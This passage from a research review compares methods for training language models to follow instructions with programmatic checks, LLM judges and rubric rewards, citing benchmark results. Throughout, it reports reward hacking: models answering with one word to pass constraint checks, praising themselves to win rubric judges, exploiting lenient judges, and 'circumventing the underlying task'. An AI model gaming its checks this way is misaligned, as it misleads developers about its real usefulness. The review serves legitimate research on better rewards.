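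Mehta and colleagues include a possible remedy in their general formula, which subtracts points when a response breaks a "penalty" criterion, but they set the weight of these penalties to zero in the instruction-following run.

Mahmoud and colleagues also offer a way to decide when to stop training. At each checkpoint, the model writes responses with the rubric in its instructions, and the researchers measure how much less probable those responses are without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing them. With the weak grader, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the grader's reward kept rising. The method can expose a weak grader with few resources, but it can't reveal what the rubric omits because the rubric is its only standard.

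### Compliance, quality and openings for gaming

No experiment has tested all these remedies on the same model. The table lists each result next to the corresponding run that used only constraint checks, where one exists.

| Remedy | Gain in compliance | Change in quality | New opening for gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model gate | +4.5 on IFBench (checks alone: +19.1) | −1.9 on AlpacaEval 2 (−12.2) | Style that the reward model favours |
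| CALIF | +7.7 on IFBench (+18.0) | +0.08 out of 10 (−1.55) | Predictable text inside the band |
| Heavier KL penalty | +0.8 on IFBench (+19.2) | None (−1.82 out of 10) | None |
| LIFT-Train | +0.8 on IFBench (+16.0) | Median length stayed above 388 words (fell to 18) | Content that only a lenient judge accepts |
| RIFL | +6.7 on AdvancedIF | Not measured separately | Self-praise, and whatever the rubric omits |
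| ComplexConstraints | +8.4 on AdvancedIF | No decline in a sample of answers | Whatever the rubric omits |

The gate and CALIF are the easiest to compare closely, because both groups trained the Tülu 3 8B DPO model on similar prompts. Both versions scored about 30% on IFBench, although the training settings differed. Yoon and colleagues' judge-based bonus brought the same model to between 27% and 28%. The three methods measure the answer in quite different ways but led to similar compliance, which suggests that the loss in compliance comes mainly from having to answer the request at all.

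Some of the compliance that these remedies give up had little value. A model that answers a request for a history chapter with "China" can pass the benchmark's check without helping the user. Training with a reward that discourages such answers will lower the model's constraint scores, even if it gives just as many useful answers. A fairer measure would count only responses that pass the check and answer the request well, but none of these studies reports that figure for every method.

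Some openings are also easier for a developer to notice than others. A developer can spot repetition from response lengths, and self-praise by reading a few answers. But a longer medical answer with more facts and more errors looks like an improvement until someone checks the facts.

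## Studies in which training on narrow checks helped

Adding judged criteria to a reward can also make the reward worse. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Precision over Diversity* that models trained only on constraints a program can check followed instructions better than models trained only on constraints that need an LLM judge. The gains extended to benchmarks that include soft constraints such as tone. This is the best evidence that training on narrow checks can be useful in itself.

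### Training on hard constraints alone

Zeng and colleagues used VerInstruct, the set of 22,000 prompts that Peng and colleagues built for VERIF. About 22% of its constraints are hard and 78% are soft. They trained each of four models three times, once on the hard constraints, once on the soft ones, and once on both. Code checked the hard constraints, and the open model Qwen3-32B judged the soft ones. A response scored 1 if it met every constraint and 0 otherwise.

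The table shows each model's average over five benchmarks. IFEval, IFBench and Multi-IF contain only hard constraints, while FollowBench and CFBench also include soft ones. Multi-IF uses IFEval's constraints in multilingual conversations.

| Starting model | Before | Hard only | Soft only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 51.56 | 57.85 | 55.18 | 57.26 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 61.98 | 64.70 | 62.43 | 65.03 |
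| Qwen3-8B | 60.58 | 62.37 | 61.54 | 61.96 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 40.65 | 46.50 | 44.11 | 46.74 |

Hard-only training beat soft-only training for every model, with less than a quarter of the data. It also improved all four models on FollowBench and CFBench. On CFBench, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 44 to 49 after hard-only training and to 47 after soft-only training.

FollowBench and CFBench also contain some hard constraints, so part of the gain may come from those. But Zeng and colleagues count a CFBench prompt as passed only if the response meets every constraint, so a model that had started to meet fewer soft constraints would have had trouble raising its score.

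### Accurate programs and lenient judges

Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to the accuracy of the reward. Three human experts labelled 200 test cases, half with hard constraints and half with soft ones, and the researchers compared automatic verdicts with these labels. "Failures caught" is the share of non-compliant responses that the checker rejected.

| Checker | Precision, hard | Failures caught, hard | Precision, soft | Failures caught, soft |
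|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 96.0% | 81.2% | – | – |
| Qwen3-32B, all constraints at once | 76.5% | 30.6% | 74.5% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, one constraint at a time | 82.6% | 59.3% | 83.5% | 54.7% |
| QwQ-32B, all constraints at once | 80.7% | 44.1% | 78.2% | 33.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one constraint at a time | 85.8% | 69.2% | 88.7% | 74.5% |

The precision of 74.5% is at most 4.5 percentage points higher than a judge would get by approving every response, since these figures imply that at least 70% of the responses met their soft constraints. Qwen3-32B approved nearly four out of five responses that broke a soft constraint. Asking it about one constraint at a time made it much stricter but required more computation.

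*STAIF* reports that 96.3% of its checking programs, written for about 1,000 hard constraints, were accurate. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. On mathematics, the programs it covers almost never accept a wrong answer but reject 7% to 14% of correct ones on average. One LLM judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers.

Gupta and Joshi note as an exception that programs that test only a stand-in for the real goal can also accept bad responses, as the usual check did in the train puzzles.

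### The noise test

To test whether the checker's accuracy matters, Zeng and colleagues repeated the hard-only training with a checker that, with probability $p$, gave the full reward regardless of the response. Scores held up while $p$ was 10% or less, then generally fell as $p$ rose. At 50%, the hard-only model scored within half a point of the soft-only and mixed models on IFEval. Zeng and colleagues conclude that precision matters more than the variety of constraints. In a separate test, adding constraints to each prompt helped at first but soon stopped.

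The noise test supports the first part of this conclusion, that inaccurate rewards do harm, but it's weaker evidence that inaccuracy explains the whole difference between hard and soft constraints. A program that normally catches 81.2% of failures still catches about 41% at 50% noise, twice the share that Qwen3-32B caught on soft constraints. The CFBench result is unclear because the paper describes the noisy hard-only model both as far better than the other two and as failing to generalise.

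Random noise also differs from a judge's mistakes, because a model can't learn to cause it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, while false acceptances that a model can trigger may ruin it. In one experiment they review, training with a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing "python" led to a final accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker. The noise test may therefore understate the damage from a lenient judge.

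A model can also trigger mistakes in a constraint check that ignores the request, because the check accepts any empty answer that meets the constraint.

### Attention to the request

Zeng and colleagues also looked for a reason hard-only training might transfer to soft constraints. They measured attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each part of the prompt as it writes. On IFEval prompts, hard-only training raised the weight on the request by 0.38 and lowered the weight on the constraints by 0.46. Soft-only training lowered the weight on the request by 0.40 and raised the weight on the constraints by 0.36. The pattern on CFBench was similar.

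Zeng and colleagues infer that the hard-only model had learned a general skill of following instructions and so needed to attend less to the constraints. If so, its lower attention would reflect better instruction following rather than neglect of the request. But attention weights don't show how a model uses the text it attends to, and a model could attend closely to a request and still answer it badly. They acknowledge that they have no quantitative measure of the skill.

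### What the comparison leaves open

Hard-only and mixed training are best treated as tied, because their averages never differ by more than 0.6 points and the paper reports no repeat runs. Its abstract states that hard-only training consistently beats mixed training, but mixed training gave the higher average for two of the four models. On CFBench, the mixed models did at least as well as the hard-only ones in all four cases. Hard-only training still has the advantage of speed. For the 32-billion-parameter model, a training step took 6.5 minutes with programs alone and 19.6 minutes with the mixture.

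A more serious limitation is that none of the three rewards scores how well the response answers the request. The judge in the mixed runs checks soft constraints, which may concern content but don't cover the whole task. The experiment therefore compares kinds of constraint and can't show whether a reward should also score how well the request is answered. The benchmarks have the same limitation, since they score whether responses satisfy constraints. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes requiring each response to pass both a program and a judge of the request, because "verifier-only training makes the model circumvent the underlying task".

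Zeng and colleagues tested writing quality only on models trained with a refined version of the mixed data. They removed prompts on which the model never earned a reward in a trial run, and allowed at most one soft constraint per prompt. The 7-billion-parameter model's average rose to 64.79. On WritingBench, a test of general writing, its score rose from 5.9 to 6.0, and the larger model's rose from 6.1 to 6.4. Training on constraints evidently doesn't have to damage writing, but the models trained only on hard constraints weren't tested for this.

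Most of the refined method's gain came from removing the impossible prompts, which by itself raised the smaller model's average to 62.73. These prompts give GRPO no training signal, so the gain may come from more useful training batches rather than more accurate verdicts.

The paper also reports that Pyatkin and colleagues' IF-RLVR lowered a model's score on school mathematics by 76.8 points, but that comparison isn't valid because they published no score from before the run.

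### The opposite result on the same dataset

Peng and colleagues had already tested hard constraints alone on VerInstruct and got a very different result. They started from Tülu 3 SFT, a version of Tülu 3 trained only on example responses, and used the reasoning model QwQ-32B as the judge. Removing the judge, which left only the hard constraints, lowered the CFBench score from 72 to 59, below the score before training.

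| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63 |
| Code for hard constraints, judge for soft | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72 |
| Code for hard constraints only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59 |
| Judge for soft constraints only | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73 |
| Judge for all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70 |

Scoring only the soft constraints even gave a slightly better result on IFEval, which contains only hard ones, than scoring only the hard constraints.

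The results most likely differ because the researchers removed the soft constraints in different ways. Zeng and colleagues built a hard-only dataset, so the reward covered every condition in the prompt. Peng and colleagues appear to have kept the original prompts and stopped scoring the soft constraints, which made up about 78% of the total. Their model could therefore ignore most of what the user asked for without losing reward.

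The judges differed too. Zeng and colleagues found that QwQ-32B caught 33.1% of soft-constraint failures when it checked all the constraints at once, compared with 20.9% for Qwen3-32B. But judge quality probably isn't the main reason for the drop on CFBench, because when Peng and colleagues replaced QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-72B, which doesn't reason before giving a verdict, the IFEval score fell by 7.6 points and the CFBench score by only one.

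The rule for combining verdicts may also have mattered. Peng and colleagues averaged the program's verdict and the judge's, so a response that met every hard constraint received at least half the reward regardless of the judge's verdict. Zeng and colleagues used an all-or-nothing rule, so a wrong verdict from the judge could change the reward from 0 to 1.

A third experiment makes the starting model an unlikely explanation. *STAIF* also trained Tülu 3 SFT with a reward for hard constraints alone. The share of CFBench prompts with every constraint met rose from 29% to 33% for that model and from 44% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. About 47% of the constraints in the *STAIF* data are soft, a much smaller share than in VerInstruct. This fits the idea that the damage grows with the share of constraints left unscored, although the datasets also differ in language and in the constraints themselves.

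(CFBench scores are comparable only within each study. Peng and colleagues label theirs as the share of prompts fully satisfied, but *STAIF* lists the same 72 as the share of individual constraints met and gives 33 for whole prompts.)

### Gains on rubric benchmarks

Tests by Yoon and colleagues on AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench provide some evidence in favour of narrow checks. For Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, plain IF-RLVR raised the share of AdvancedIF prompts on which a response met every criterion from 41.13% to 44.61%. This gain is about three times the variation between repeated tests of the trained model. On FollowBench, the average share of constraints met rose from 76.30% to 80.05%.

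The same model improved on six of nine measures. IF-RLVR produced 14 gains across the five settings. Nine of the 14 came from the two settings with thinking, and four of the 14 were on ComplexBench's format score, the measure closest to the training constraints. Qwen3-1.7B without thinking got worse on all nine measures.

These gains are compatible with the decline in answer quality on IFBench. Most of the criteria in an AdvancedIF rubric can be about conditions, with only one about the request, as in the hiking example. A model can therefore raise its score by handling conditions better while its answers become less thorough. Qwen3-4B's utility score on ComplexBench fell slightly in thinking mode.

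Constraint rewards may also preserve variety better than some other rewards. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) examined models trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model. The model trained on instruction-following rewards kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, compared with 88% for one trained on code. In creative writing, these models tied with the base model. However, a base model may have less quality to lose than the models in Yoon and colleagues' experiments.

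### Rewarding the format of mathematics answers

Training a model on a check that ignores correctness can still make its answers more accurate. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025; not the DeepSeekMath-V2 team) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with a reward for putting anything in an answer box, right or wrong. After 300 steps, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, had risen 13.8 points from 49.4%. A reward for correct answers raised it by 29.1 points.

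Most of the format gain seems to come from the model writing Python code more often. Before format training, it wrote code in 65% of its solutions, although it had no way to run it. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 35.0% without. Format training raised the share of solutions with code to about 93%. The gain disappeared when the reward also required responses not to contain the word "python". Making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points, about as much as the format reward did.

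The result depends heavily on the model, because the format reward helps or hurts according to which existing habits it reinforces. Llama and OLMo models gained little from it or got worse. One OLMo model wrote code in 98% of its solutions but was more accurate when it didn't. The format reward lowered its accuracy, but a version that also ruled out "python" raised it by 8.9 points.

Researchers still disagree about the explanation, and most of the debate concerns an even stranger result. Rewards assigned at random raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 21.4 points. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's clipping rule, which can strengthen responses that are already likely. Other papers offer different accounts:

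- *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the model had seen MATH-500 during its original training and that random rewards helped it recall the answers. On newly generated ten-step calculations, random rewards gave no meaningful gain.
- *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also proposes memorisation and includes format-only rewards in its account.
- Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that random rewards can help even without such contamination.
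- *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) explains the gains by the starting model, the information in the prompt, and the useful behaviour the model can already produce.

The memorisation account has substantial support. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from their first 60%, compared with only 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, though they still regard the question as open. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also object, on practical grounds, that a claimed improvement in reasoning should at least beat what a few worked examples in the prompt achieve without training.

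In all these accounts, the model's existing abilities matter, whether those are writing code, recalling answers or something else. The format reward can bring out such an ability but can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one.

### Conditions that may separate help from harm

The difficulty of the constraints probably matters, since Yoon and colleagues found the largest losses on the hardest ones. VerInstruct's constraints are probably easier to meet than IFTrain's because they came from existing responses. Peng and colleagues had a language model describe features that a response already had, and they set length limits from its actual length. Most prompts were therefore built from a full answer that met the constraints, and a very short answer would fail any minimum length set this way. But none of these studies trained the same model separately on easy and hard constraints and then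 rated its answers, so the effect of easier constraints is conjecture.

The benefit of reasoning before answering is also conjecture, because Yoon and colleagues trained their thinking models with different settings. Reasoning could help a model find shortcuts as well. GPT-5 mini used more shortcuts at higher reasoning effort in Helff and colleagues' train puzzles.

The evidence on the length of training is more direct. Shao and colleagues' format-only run reached 71.4% on MATH-500 at step 150 but fell back to about 63% by step 300, while the run rewarded for correct answers stayed near 78%. In Goldstein and colleagues' study, answers likewise kept getting shorter after the reward had levelled off. Zeng and colleagues' runs were also shorter than Yoon and colleagues'. Zeng and colleagues' listed settings allow at most 76,800 uses of a prompt, about a fifth of the number in most of Yoon and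 colleagues' runs. Both groups used the same light KL penalty, so the penalty can't explain the difference in results. How much the shorter training helped is unknown, because the models and data differed too.

What the evaluation measures has the clearest effect on whether training on narrow checks appears to help. Yoon and colleagues scored the same responses for constraint satisfaction and for quality, and the two scores moved in opposite directions. A single model could therefore show both the gains that Zeng and colleagues found and the losses that Yoon and colleagues found. Rating the hard-only models' answers against the bare requests would show whether this happened.
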